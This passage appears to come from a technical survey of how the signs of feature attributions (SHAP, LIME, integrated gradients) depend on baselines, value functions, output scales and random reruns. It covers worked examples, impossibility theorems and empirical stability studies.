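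For images, Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives to a constant-colour baseline, including a blurred copy of the image, random noise and a sample of training images. Averaging over training images avoids dependence on any single baseline, but the user must then choose a distribution of baselines, and they ask whether this only postpones the problem. They also tested the baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output fell. The removed pixels must be replaced with something, and the blurred baseline did especially well when the test replaced them with blurred ones. They do not name a best baseline.

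Sarpong and Commey cite this article as showing that a zero baseline and a mean baseline can disagree on the sign of most features. The article does not support that claim, because its maps plot absolute values and it gives no count of signs. The calculations above prove that such reversals are possible, but not that they are common.

### Correlated features

In the next example, the background data stay the same and only the rule for absent features changes. A credit score is f = x₁ − 0.2x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is the size of the applicant's mortgage. Both are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, because people with higher incomes take out larger mortgages. The applicant has a value of 1 on both, so her score is 0.8.

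Under the interventional rule, the mortgage scores −0.2 × (1 − 0) = −0.20.

Under the conditional rule, we use the known feature to estimate the other. If we know only that her mortgage is 1, we expect her income to be 0.8, so v({2}) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If we know only her income, we expect her mortgage to be 0.8, so v({1}) = 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The mortgage's Shapley value is ½(0.6 − 0) + ½(0.8 − 0.84) = +0.28.

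The positive attribution arises because a large mortgage suggests a high income, which raises the credit score. The negative attribution arises because the model subtracts points for the mortgage itself. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off part of the mortgage would help needs the negative sign, while someone who knows only the size of the mortgage and wants to predict the credit score needs the positive one.

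If the correlation is ρ, the conditional score of the mortgage is 0.6ρ − 0.2, which changes sign at ρ = ⅓. The conditional sign can therefore depend on how accurate the estimate of the correlation is. Estimating the correlation is easy with two normally distributed features, but dozens of features of different kinds require a separate statistical model of the data. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers have used normal distributions, copulas (which model the dependence between features separately from their individual distributions) and generative models. They point out that using a generative model raises the question of how accurate that model is.

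### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the interventional rule in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. As Sarpong and Commey summarise the argument, the conditional rule confuses association with causation, and the interventional rule is right for almost all uses. For example, if we drop the mortgage from the model, so that f = x₁, the interventional rule gives the mortgage a score of zero. The conditional rule gives it +0.40, although the model doesn't use it. That score would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know which columns a lender's model uses, although it might interest an auditor who is looking for columns that act as proxies for each other.

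Aas, Jullum and Løland, by contrast, opposed the interventional rule for applications in risk management. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, they argue that it evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur, which can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

This objection is strongest if the correlation is perfect. Suppose every applicant's mortgage equals her income in standard units. The models x₁ − 0.2x₂ and −0.2x₁ + x₂ then give the same output for every real applicant, so no test on real data could distinguish them. The interventional rule gives the mortgage −0.20 in the first model and +1.00 in the second. The sign depends on how each model treats combinations of income and mortgage that no applicant has, which may be an accident of training. The conditional rule gives both features +0.40 in both models. This describes the data reasonably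 well, but it hides a difference between the models that would matter if applicants started paying off their mortgages early.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave the dispute its usual labels. It calls interventional scores "true to the model" because they credit only features the model uses, and conditional scores "true to the data" because they account for correlations between features. Using two real-world applications, the paper argues that neither rule is right in general and the choice should depend on the application. This seems right for the mortgage example, where each sign suits a different user.

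The choice is harder if the user wants a causal explanation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the expected value of an absent feature. It uses the mortgage we would expect if someone set the income to 1, rather than the mortgage we would expect after observing an income of 1. The result depends on why the features are correlated. For linear models with two features, the paper shows that the causal scores equal the interventional ones if a common cause produces the correlation, and the conditional ones if the features influence each other. In the credit example, the same substitution gives two further answers.

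| Assumption about income and mortgage | Score of income | Score of mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause affects both (same as interventional) | +1.00 | −0.20 |
| Income affects the mortgage | +0.92 | −0.12 |
| The mortgage affects income | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Each affects the other (same as conditional) | +0.52 | +0.28 |

Every row has the same model and the same correlation of 0.8, and the scores in each row sum to 0.80. The sign of the mortgage's score depends on the direction of cause and effect, which nobody can infer from the model or the correlation. Common sense rules out the third row in this example, but it might not if the features were two laboratory measurements or two economic indicators.

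*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes controversy over the right way to turn a model into a Shapley game. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default. They recommend also discussing the conditional version where the correlation is structural, for example where one column is a function of another. They also want every study to name the rule it used.

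### Log-odds or probability

Many classifiers first compute log-odds, which can be any number, and then convert them to a probability between 0 and 1. A user can explain either output, and the choice can reverse the sign of a feature's Shapley value.

Suppose a model predicts an infection from a symptom (feature 1) and a laboratory test (feature 2). The patient whose prediction we want to explain has the symptom and a positive test, and the single reference patient has neither.

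| Known features | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| Symptom only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Positive test only | 5 | 0.993 |
| Both | 6.2 | 0.998 |

In log-odds, the symptom's Shapley value is ½(−1 − 0) + ½(6.2 − 5) = +0.10. In probability, it is ½(0.269 − 0.500) + ½(0.998 − 0.993), or about −0.11. The symptom lowers the output without the positive test and raises it with the test. In log-odds, the increase is slightly larger than the decrease, but in probability the decrease is 23 percentage points and the increase is only half a point, because the test alone has already brought the probability close to 1.

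With a single reference, this reversal can happen only if the feature raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others, depending on which other features are known. Log-odds and probability rise and fall together, so a feature that always raises one always raises the other.

With background data, however, the choice between log-odds and probability can reverse a sign even in a model with a single feature. Suppose nine in ten background patients have log-odds of −1 and one in ten has log-odds of 10. The average is 0.1, so for a patient with log-odds of 0, the feature's Shapley value is −0.1. Her probability is 0.50 and the background average is 0.34, so on the probability scale the value is +0.16. The signs differ because the extreme patients have a much larger effect on the average log-odds than on the average probability.

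### How local is a Shapley value?

A Shapley value explains one prediction, but the background data usually cover the whole population. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show the consequences with a step function. Their model outputs 2x₂² if x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, and both features follow a standard normal distribution. They hold x₂ at 2 and vary x₁, so the output is 8 when x₁ is positive and −4 otherwise.

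SHAP and LIME each give x₁ a score that does not depend on its distance from the step. The Shapley value is +3.75 for every positive x₁ and −3.75 for every negative one, so an input at x₁ = 2 gets the same score as one at 0.01. One would expect x₁ to matter most near the step, where a small change could alter the output by 12, whereas a small change at x₁ = 2 would have no effect.

Fitting a straight line to the model near the input can also get the sign wrong. To the left of the step, a larger x₂ lowers the output. But for inputs just left of the step, the neighbourhood also includes points from the right, where a larger x₂ raises the output twice as strongly. In the experiment, the linear fit gave x₂ a positive score for x₁ between about −0.4 and 0, although the effect of x₂ there is negative.

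Neighbourhood SHAP keeps the Shapley formula but gives more weight to background cases that resemble the input. A case at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is a bandwidth and D is measured over the absent features only. With a very large σ, the result is ordinary SHAP. As σ approaches zero, all scores shrink to zero, because the input is then compared only with near copies of itself.

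Changing the bandwidth can reverse a score's sign in real data. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a model's prediction of bicycle hires for a hot day (scaled temperature 0.82, against a median of 0.50). Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive score, and Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a negative one. They conclude that warmth generally increases hires but reduces them on very hot days. For a Boston district with a high LSTAT (the measure of lower-status population), the score for LSTAT was negative with ordinary SHAP and positive with the small bandwidth.

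The evidence offered for both readings is a set of correlations in the data. The correlation between temperature and hires is +0.47 across all days, but −0.08 among days within 0.05 of the explained temperature. For LSTAT and house prices, the correlation is −0.76 overall and +0.15 among similar districts. These correlations are consistent with the readings, but they are weak evidence because −0.08 is close to zero and both local correlations describe the actual hires and prices, whereas the scores describe the model.

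The check matters because the bandwidth can reverse a sign without any change in the model's behaviour. In the age illustration, the model is a straight line with a slope of +0.02 everywhere. Suppose the background data are three people aged 38 and one aged 66. Their average age is 45, so ordinary SHAP gives the 40-year-old's age a score of −0.10. With a bandwidth of 5 years, the 66-year-old has almost no weight, so the average drops to 38 and the score becomes +0.04.

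A neighbourhood score is a difference from an average, so a negative score does not necessarily mean a negative slope. On an unusually hot day, most of the neighbours are cooler, so a negative score suggests that hires fall as the temperature rises. On an unusually cold day, most of the neighbours are warmer, so the same score would suggest that hires rise with temperature.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also propose Smoothed SHAP, which averages the ordinary Shapley values of similar people instead of changing the comparison group. They applied it to a 42-year-old woman for whom a model wrongly predicted a low income. Her own Shapley values were positive for age and negative for education, while the averages over similar people had the opposite signs. This difference indicates that the individual scores are unstable, but the averages don't correct them. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues acknowledge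 that smoothing can produce scores that misrepresent the model.

Neighbourhood SHAP also relies less on unrealistic inputs, whose use is disputed, because nearby background cases produce fewer impossible combinations of features. To test this, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built a deceptive model that predicted reoffending from race alone when the input looked real and from an irrelevant column when it looked artificial. For ten randomly chosen people, the deception affected Neighbourhood SHAP less than KernelSHAP. Neighbourhood SHAP still needs a bandwidth and a measure of distance, and the researchers warn that distances become less meaningful with many features. They recommend plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths, so that users can see sign changes that would not show at a single bandwidth. This takes little extra computation because each new bandwidth only reweights outputs that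 the model has already produced.

### When a disagreement is informative

Generalizing from examples like these, Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two attribution methods about a prediction is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, the disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model".

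The age illustration fits this principle. A user who sees a score of +0.04 in one report and −0.10 in another learns that the background data differed, but she learns no more about the model than she could from either score alone. The principle is also a sensible warning when comparing, say, a gradient map with KernelSHAP, because several choices differ at once.

As a general rule, though, it is too strong. In the fertiliser example, the score changed from +0.125 to −0.10 when only the share of wet background fields changed. In an additive model, the fertiliser's interventional score would depend only on how many background fields were fertilised, so the reversal proves that the fertiliser's effect in this model depends on the soil. In the infection example, the score changed sign between log-odds and probability under a single reference, which shows that the symptom's effect changes direction.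 In both cases the explanations used different value functions, but their disagreement still revealed something about the model because only one choice had changed and we knew which.

If two methods compute Shapley values with the same value function, their exact results must be identical. Any remaining disagreement comes from sampling or a software error, not from the model. Sarpong and Commey's practical advice handles this case better than the principle does. They suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing value functions and baselines, and then measuring each method's approximation error against a run with more samples. No one should report a substantive disagreement unless all of this matches.

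They also propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions:

- **The question:** the model and its output (including whether it is a log-odds or a probability), the definition and display of the features, and the reference data.
- **The method:** the value function, the path or sampling design, the mathematical requirements that the method meets, and the number of samples with their random seeds and variance.
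- **The evidence:** a check that the scores respond to changes in the model or its training labels, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses of the method in that setting.

They present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It would require a study to disclose every choice that reversed a sign in this section, which is an improvement over a chart with unlabelled bars. But disclosure does not show whether a different choice would have reversed the sign. One of their sample reports describes a credit-risk model with 1,000 reference cases and the interventional rule, and gives a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. A reader of that report could reproduce the score for income but would not know whether its sign would stay the same under the conditional rule.

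Sarpong and Commey hold that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers omit the baseline or claim that their result is the only correct one. That is fair to researchers, but a user has to choose a baseline before she can state it. Her question sometimes settles the choice. An applicant who asks why she scored lower than people who received loans needs those people as the background data. But her question does not determine whether to use last year's borrowers or those of the past ten years, and the average ages of the two groups might be 38 and 45. If she has no reason to prefer either group, she can compute the attribution score against both and rely on its sign only if the two results agree. In the model from the age illustration, the signs differ for a 40-year-old.

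## Proofs about what attributions cannot guarantee

The sign reversals calculated so far came from particular methods and settings. Several theorems cover whole families of methods at once, and they limit how far a better baseline or a newer method can make signs dependable. The theorems' scope depends on their assumptions, and some of the papers' claims go beyond what was proved.

### Completeness leaves the slope open

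*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* studies methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores φ_j sum to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output over the reference data:

Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E f(X).

A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if it scores each feature in an additive model (a sum of functions of one feature each) as if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

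If the model has only one feature, completeness alone fixes that feature's attribution at f(x) − E f(X), which does not include the slope of the model at x. Suppose a credit score depends only on income, measured in thousands of dollars. An applicant who earns 40 gets a score of 500, and the reference data consist of four people who earn 20, 30, 60 and 70. Each of the four models below is continuous and has three straight pieces, joined at incomes of 35 and 45.

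| Model | Points per extra thousand, between 35 and 45 | Outputs at 20 and 30 | Outputs at 60 and 70 | Average output | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 450, 450 | 520, 500 | 480 | +20 |
| B | +10 | 450, 450 | 580, 600 | 520 | −20 |
| C | −10 | 550, 550 | 420, 400 | 480 | +20 |
| D | −10 | 550, 550 | 480, 500 | 520 | −20 |

A raise would help this applicant under models A and B and hurt her under C and D, but income's attribution is positive for A and C and negative for B and D. An analyst who sees only the +20 cannot tell whether it came from A or C. If model A were flat above 45, its average output would be 500 and income's attribution would be zero, even though each extra thousand near 40 would still add ten points.

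### The theorem and its proof

The general theorem is about a user who wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value. The output might rise, for example, or fall. She sees the attributions and nothing else. Her specificity is her chance of answering "rises" correctly, in the worst case over all models that rise in the specified way. Her sensitivity is the corresponding chance for "falls". The theorem states that, for every complete and linear method,

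specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a fair coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so in the worst case using the attributions is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the interval of radius δ. In the example, one person with an income of 20 would be enough. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, because the common ReLU networks are piecewise linear and can reproduce any function of this kind.

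The proof generalises the table. It uses two models that ignore every feature except one, where the first model rises near the input and the second falls. By linearity and completeness, the ignored features score zero, and the remaining feature's score is the model's output minus its average output. Changing a model away from the input shifts this average without affecting the behaviour near the input, so both models can have identical attributions. If a user who sees these attributions answers "falls" with probability h, she is right about the rising model with probability 1 − h and about the falling one with probability h. These probabilities sum to 1.

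### How much the theorem covers

This is a worst-case result. The models in the proof need not fit any data, and the theorem does not imply that SHAP's signs are wrong half the time for models people train in practice. The paper acknowledges that the training data or the learning algorithm might supply structure that makes attributions more informative.

It therefore adds a result about averages over the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution, at the input x = 1. The paper claims that the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of these models. For n = 2 and reference values of −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which covers 31% of the models. The paper's condition, that xⁿ averages between ½ and 1 in the reference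 data, is too weak to guarantee this range. If every reference value is 0.9, the signs agree for about 99% of the models. The claim holds if the reference data also average zero.

The paper also tests SHAP and integrated gradients on networks trained on eight data sets. Both methods were mostly close to random guessing about whether raising a feature would raise the output. This fits the theorem, but a linear model would give much the same result, because the sign of its SHAP score matches the slope only when the feature is above average, which is about half the time. Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, as one would expect, since no value lies below the minimum. At least for tabular data, the poor results may therefore be due more to the choice of reference than to the complexity of the networks.

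For the same reason, linear models are only a partial exception to the theorem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* notes that every method recovers a linear model's behaviour exactly, which is true if the user knows the reference and divides each attribution by the feature's difference from it. In the example f = 2a − b, dividing income's attribution of −4 by 3 − 5 gives the correct slope of +2, but the negative sign alone wrongly suggests that the output falls as income rises.

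The theorem still holds when the model's steepness is limited, but other methods can avoid it. The gradient always answers the question correctly for a small enough change in the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even then, because they depend on how the model treats distant reference data. For larger changes, the user can query the model at many nearby inputs. The paper estimates that about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This estimate assumes a limit on the model's steepness, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. For a single feature such as income, a few queries between 35 and 45 would show the difference between models A and C.

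The paper's practical example is a study of cancer trials. The study concluded that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how the treatment affects survival, because their Shapley values were near zero. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because dropping a criterion is a yes-or-no change and the proof requires features with more than a few values. The inference is still unsafe because a Shapley value is an average in which positive and negative effects can cancel. Rerunning the analysis without the criterion would show whether it affects the hazard ratio.

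### Useful advice cannot always vary smoothly

A user may not care about slopes as long as the explanation tells her how to get a better decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, start from this need. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that would help the user whenever one is within her reach. Formally, if she can move her input x by at most δ, the attribution must satisfy

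φ(x) = α(y − x), with α > 0,

for some reachable input y that gives her a good enough result. The attribution can have any length, and any helpful direction will do. If nothing within reach would help, the attribution can be anything.

They also want explanations to be robust, which they define as continuous, so that a tiny change in the input does not make the attribution jump. They prove that, for every δ above zero, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The assumptions are mild. The user's benefit must depend only on the model's outputs before and after she changes her input, some change in output must satisfy her when an unchanged output would not, and she must be able to change her input along some straight line longer than δ. Unlike the theorem about complete and linear methods, this one applies to every attribution method,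 but the conflict arises only at certain inputs.

Van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired the paper's running example. A single feature is enough to illustrate it. Let x be the brightness of the background minus that of the person. The system accepts a photograph if it has enough contrast, say x² ≥ 1. The user can change x by at most 1.5.

At x = −0.6, the user can darken the background to reach −1 but cannot reach +1, so the attribution must be negative. At x = +0.6, she can succeed only by lightening the background, so the attribution must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between. But the system rejects every photograph in that range, and the user could fix each of them, so an attribution of zero would leave her without the advice she needs.

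At x = 0, midway between the two accepted regions, darkening and lightening the photograph work equally well. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, is continuous and gives 2x for the model f = x². At the midpoint this is zero, which doesn't indicate which way to change the photograph. A counterfactual explanation points to the nearest accepted photograph. It gives −0.99 at x = −0.01 and +0.99 at x = +0.01, so two photographs that look identical get opposite signs, and each sign correctly gives the shorter way to an accepted photograph. A sign change between nearly identical inputs therefore doesn't prove that an explanation method is faulty.

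Fokkema and colleagues also give an example in which integrated gradients point the wrong way over a wide range of inputs. The model is f(x) = exp(−x²), the baseline is 0, and the user wants a lower output. Completeness fixes the score at f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. A user at x = 2 who lowers x because the score is negative would move towards the peak and raise the output. The sign is still correct as a comparison with the baseline, because the output is about 0.02 at x = 2 and 1 at x = 0.

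How often the conflict matters depends on the model. For yes-or-no decisions where the user can change the input in any way, Fokkema and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if the accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each input then has a single nearest accepted point, which moves smoothly with the input. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but adding one squared feature can break it. For yes-or-no decisions, the inputs with several equally near accepted points form a set of zero volume, but many users may be close to that set and see their advice reverse after a small correction to their data. Where the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity, because the explanation is meant to give useful advice.

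As a preliminary idea, they also suggest giving the user a set of attributions. In the photograph example, the set would contain only "darker" at −0.6, both "darker" and "lighter" at 0, and only "lighter" at +0.6. The set would still change abruptly at −0.5 and +0.5, where an option comes into reach, but no sign would switch directly to its opposite, because the user sees both options in between. The usual chart, with one bar per feature, cannot display such a set. They also suggest explaining the decision through a more abstract feature. "Increase the contrast" is the same advice on both sides of the midpoint, although the user has to work out how to do it.

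### Credit for features that play no local role

The theorem about complete and linear methods covers any reference data that includes values far from the input. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) shows more exactly how distant parts of a model enter a Shapley value. In one of its models, x₆ switches the output between x₁ + x₂ (when x₆ ≤ 0) and x₃ + x₄ (when x₆ > 0). All features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so the interventional and conditional rules agree and correlation cannot explain the effect.

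For an input with x₁ = 0.2, x₃ = 0.8 and x₆ = −0.5, changing x₃ alone does not change the output. But x₃ has a Shapley value of +0.20, while x₁, which the model does use here, has only +0.15. In half of all orders, x₃ is revealed before the switch, when there is still a 50% chance that the model will use it, so revealing it raises the expected output by 0.4. In the other half, revealing it adds nothing.

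The theorem covers models that divide the inputs into boxes and are linear within each box, again with independent features. Shapley values of a sum are sums of Shapley values, so the proof treats each box separately and adds up the results. For a feature l that plays no part in defining the boxes, their formula simplifies to

φ_l = (x_l − mean of feature l) · Σ_k c_k a_{l,k}.

Here a_{l,k} is the slope of feature l in box k. The weight c_k is the probability that the input falls in box k, given the features revealed before l, averaged over all orders.

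If the slopes in other boxes have the opposite sign and are steep enough, they can reverse the sign of the score. This is why the fertiliser's score changed sign in the previous section, where its slope was +1 on wet soil and −2 on dry soil. When half the background fields are wet, the weights for our wet field are ¾ and ¼, and the score is ½(¾ · 1 − ¼ · 2) = +0.125. When a fifth are wet, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is negative.

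Amoukou and Brunel's theorem supports a narrower claim than the one they make, which is that Shapley values and LIME can give importance to features that neither influence the output nor depend statistically on features that do. In the theorem, a feature is irrelevant if it has no slope in the input's own box and does not help define the boxes, even if it has a slope in another box, as x₃ does. The formula gives exactly zero to a feature that has no slope in any box and does not help define them. Whether x₃ deserves credit therefore depends, as in the mortgage example, on what the user wants to know.

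They offer an experiment for LIME but no proof. LIME gave non-zero coefficients to a feature that the model used only on the other side of the switch. This is unsurprising because LIME's default neighbourhood is wide.

### R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates) as a remedy. For every case in a data set, it measures how much the prediction worsens when each feature is left out, which gives the case a profile with one number per feature. A clustering algorithm then groups cases with similar profiles, and each case's explanation is the average profile of its group. R-LOCO assigns a new input to the group it is closest to on average.

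They prove that, for features that do not define the boxes, the scores depend only on the model's behaviour in one box if the group lies entirely within it. Cases from other boxes distort the scores in proportion to their share of the group. In simulations of the switch model, R-LOCO found 97% of the locally used features, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for Shapley values. The Shapley figure is hard to reconcile with their own formula, which gives used features ¾ of their value and unused ones ¼. That should put about 80% of the used features in the top two.

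R-LOCO did less well, at 67%, on a model in which features multiply each other, because it relies on effects roughly adding up within each region. Its scores also don't show the direction of a feature's effect, because they measure an increase in error. An applicant could not learn from them whether her income raised or lowered her credit score.

Ignoring direction can also group together cases with opposite slopes. In the model f = x₂ · sgn(x₁), where sgn(x₁) is −1 or +1 depending on the sign of x₁, the slope of x₂ reverses as x₁ crosses zero. If both features average to zero, leaving out either one increases the squared error by x₂² on both sides, so R-LOCO cannot separate the two regions. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge this and suggest adding the signed change in the prediction to each profile, but cases with opposite slopes can still have identical profiles. For example, the output is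 −0.5 both when x₁ is negative and x₂ = 0.5 and when x₁ is positive and x₂ = −0.5. Leaving out either feature makes the prediction zero in both cases, so the signed changes are also the same.

### Rankings across equally good models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in their preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider many models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They study global importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value, and the resulting rankings. These scores are never negative, so the theorem does not concern the sign of a feature's attribution in one model's prediction.

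The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives the first more importance and another gives the second more. Under this assumption, no ranking of features can be faithful (it matches each model's importance scores), stable (it is the same for all models) and complete (it orders every pair of features) at once. Completeness here is unrelated to the completeness property of SHAP. A complete ranking must place one of the two correlated features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But some model gives the lower-ranked feature more importance, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

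The conclusion is very close to the assumption, so the main question is when the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue convincingly that it holds for features that are interchangeable in the data, if the training procedure has no built-in preference and rarely produces exact ties. Their claim that it holds for any positively correlated features is too strong. If the outcome is 10x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the correlation is 0.3, no accurate model will rank x₂ first.

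They verified their framework themselves in Lean, a computer proof checker, and report 305 theorems and lemmas, many of them definitions or single steps. This check confirms that the conclusions follow from the stated assumptions, but not that real data satisfy those assumptions. The main argument is short enough for readers to check without Lean. The rest of the preprint needs more careful reading. For instance, it describes *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

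The proposed remedy, DASH, averages absolute SHAP values over separately trained models, preferably 25 or more, and reports ties between interchangeable features. The average is more stable, but it describes a typical model, and a customer wants to know about the model used to make a decision about her.

A similar argument would apply to signs if equally good models gave a feature opposite attributions. The previous section's two models of perfectly correlated income and mortgage do this under the interventional rule. By retraining its model, a bank could switch from one to the other and reverse the explanation it gives a customer without changing her credit score.

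## Repeated runs on real data

The calculations and proofs so far show that a sign can reverse, but not how often this happens in practice. Researchers can measure how often by explaining the same predictions several times while changing one thing, such as the random seed, the background rows, the encoding of a feature or the training run. The studies in this section did this with real data, but they measured how far scores or rankings moved, and none counted how often a feature's score for a single prediction changed sign.

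### What a sign-flip rate would measure

The sign-flip rate is the share of features whose attributions have opposite signs in two explanations of the same prediction. Suppose that rerunning a method gives a feature normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02. About 69% of runs then give a positive score and 31% a negative one. Two independent runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or about 43%. Only the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation matters:

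| Mean ÷ standard deviation | One run has the wrong sign | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The features that matter least therefore account for most of the sign-flip rate. Suppose an explanation has ten features, two with a mean score of 0.20 and eight with a mean of 0.01, all with a standard deviation of 0.02. The sign-flip rate over all ten is 34%, although the two large scores practically never change sign. Weighting each feature by the size of its mean score reduces the rate to 7%. A sign-flip rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report which features they counted and how large the scores were.

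Rankings are a poor substitute for signs, because researchers usually rank features by the absolute value of their scores. A score that goes from +0.05 to −0.05 keeps its rank, and scores of +0.050 and +0.049 can easily swap ranks without either coming near zero.

### Rerunning LIME and SHAP

Researchers have known for years that LIME's output depends on the random seed. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, show a photograph of a matchstick for which LIME produces a different heatmap when only the seed changes. They compared heatmaps with similarity scores and did not count sign changes. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, write that LIME's coefficients can differ between runs "even by sign". They do not report how often this happens, and they exclude LIME and SHAP from their experiments because both are known to be unstable.

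In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied reruns of SHAP in much more detail. They used four main data sets: German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 features), Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). They trained five kinds of model, kept each trained model fixed, and explained every test case five times. Each run used a new draw of 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's official tutorials. They compared all ten pairs of runs for each case.

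The results varied widely between data sets. For FT-Transformer, a neural network, with randomly drawn background rows, the feature with the largest absolute score differed in 4.4% of pairs of runs on German Credit, 5.9% on Diabetes and 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit. For 68% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, that feature was not the same in all five runs.

Most of this variation probably comes from the background rows. On the three data sets with at most ten features, KernelSHAP could evaluate every feature set, so little else could vary between runs. On Diabetes, the disagreement disappeared when Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training rows as background. On German Credit, where KernelSHAP sampled 1,024 of 65,536 feature sets, the top three features differed in roughly 9–13% of pairs for the neural networks, even with the full background.

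One German Credit applicant shows how rankings and signs can come apart. The model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, and two of the runs had no feature in common among their top three. Hwang and colleagues list six features:

| Feature | Median score | Range over five runs | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 |
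| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 |

All six scores stayed positive in every run, although the feature that counted most against the applicant varied between runs. These results cover only one applicant and leave out ten features, which may include the ones with scores near zero. Five runs are also few. A feature whose sign has a 43% chance of differing between two runs still gets five positive scores in a row about 16% of the time.

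Hwang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between two runs' lists of signed scores, which limits how large a sign change can be. If a feature scores +0.04 in one run and −0.03 in the other, the lists are at least 0.07 apart, regardless of the other features' scores. Almost no pair exceeded the distance threshold, which works out to between 0.12 and 0.13 for the four data sets. So in nearly all pairs, the two scores of any feature that changed sign differed by at most 13 percentage points of predicted probability.

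Their comparison with explanations that use the whole training set as background gives a tighter limit. On Give Me Some Credit, the distance from a run to this reference explanation averaged 0.006 to 0.010, depending on the model. So in a typical comparison, a wrong sign could only affect scores of about one percentage point or less. This may still matter to a borrower, because only 6.7% of people in this data set default.

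Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for confident predictions (a probability above 90% or below 10%) and uncertain ones (between 40% and 60%). The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on Give Me Some Credit the rankings were sometimes less stable for confident predictions. The researchers suggest this may be because the scores are small and close together. SHAP scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so if a borrower has a predicted risk of 2% and the average is 7%, her ten scores sum to −0.05. Unless large positive and negative scores cancel, many of them must be close to zero, where signs are also least stable.

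With many features, some scores may be exactly zero. In a further experiment on heart arrhythmia data with 278 features, Hwang and colleagues let each explanation keep only ten non-zero scores. Of all the features selected in either of two runs, about a third were selected in both, so roughly half of the ten features in one run scored zero in the other. A change from positive to zero is not a sign change as defined here, but the user sees a bar disappear. Researchers who report sign-flip rates would need to explain how they treat such cases.

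### The noise floor and the encoding of age

When a score moves after someone changes a setting, it might have moved as much without the change. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) therefore compares the effect of a new encoding with a noise floor, measured by rerunning each method on the original encoding with different seeds.

Patel trained a random forest on the Adult census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. He kept the forest fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin. He tried 3, 5 and 10 bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people, and explained the same 120 predictions each time. KernelSHAP used 40 background rows and three repeats, while LIME used 5,000 samples and five repeats. Patel switched off LIME's own binning, which would have binned age even when he left the ages unchanged.

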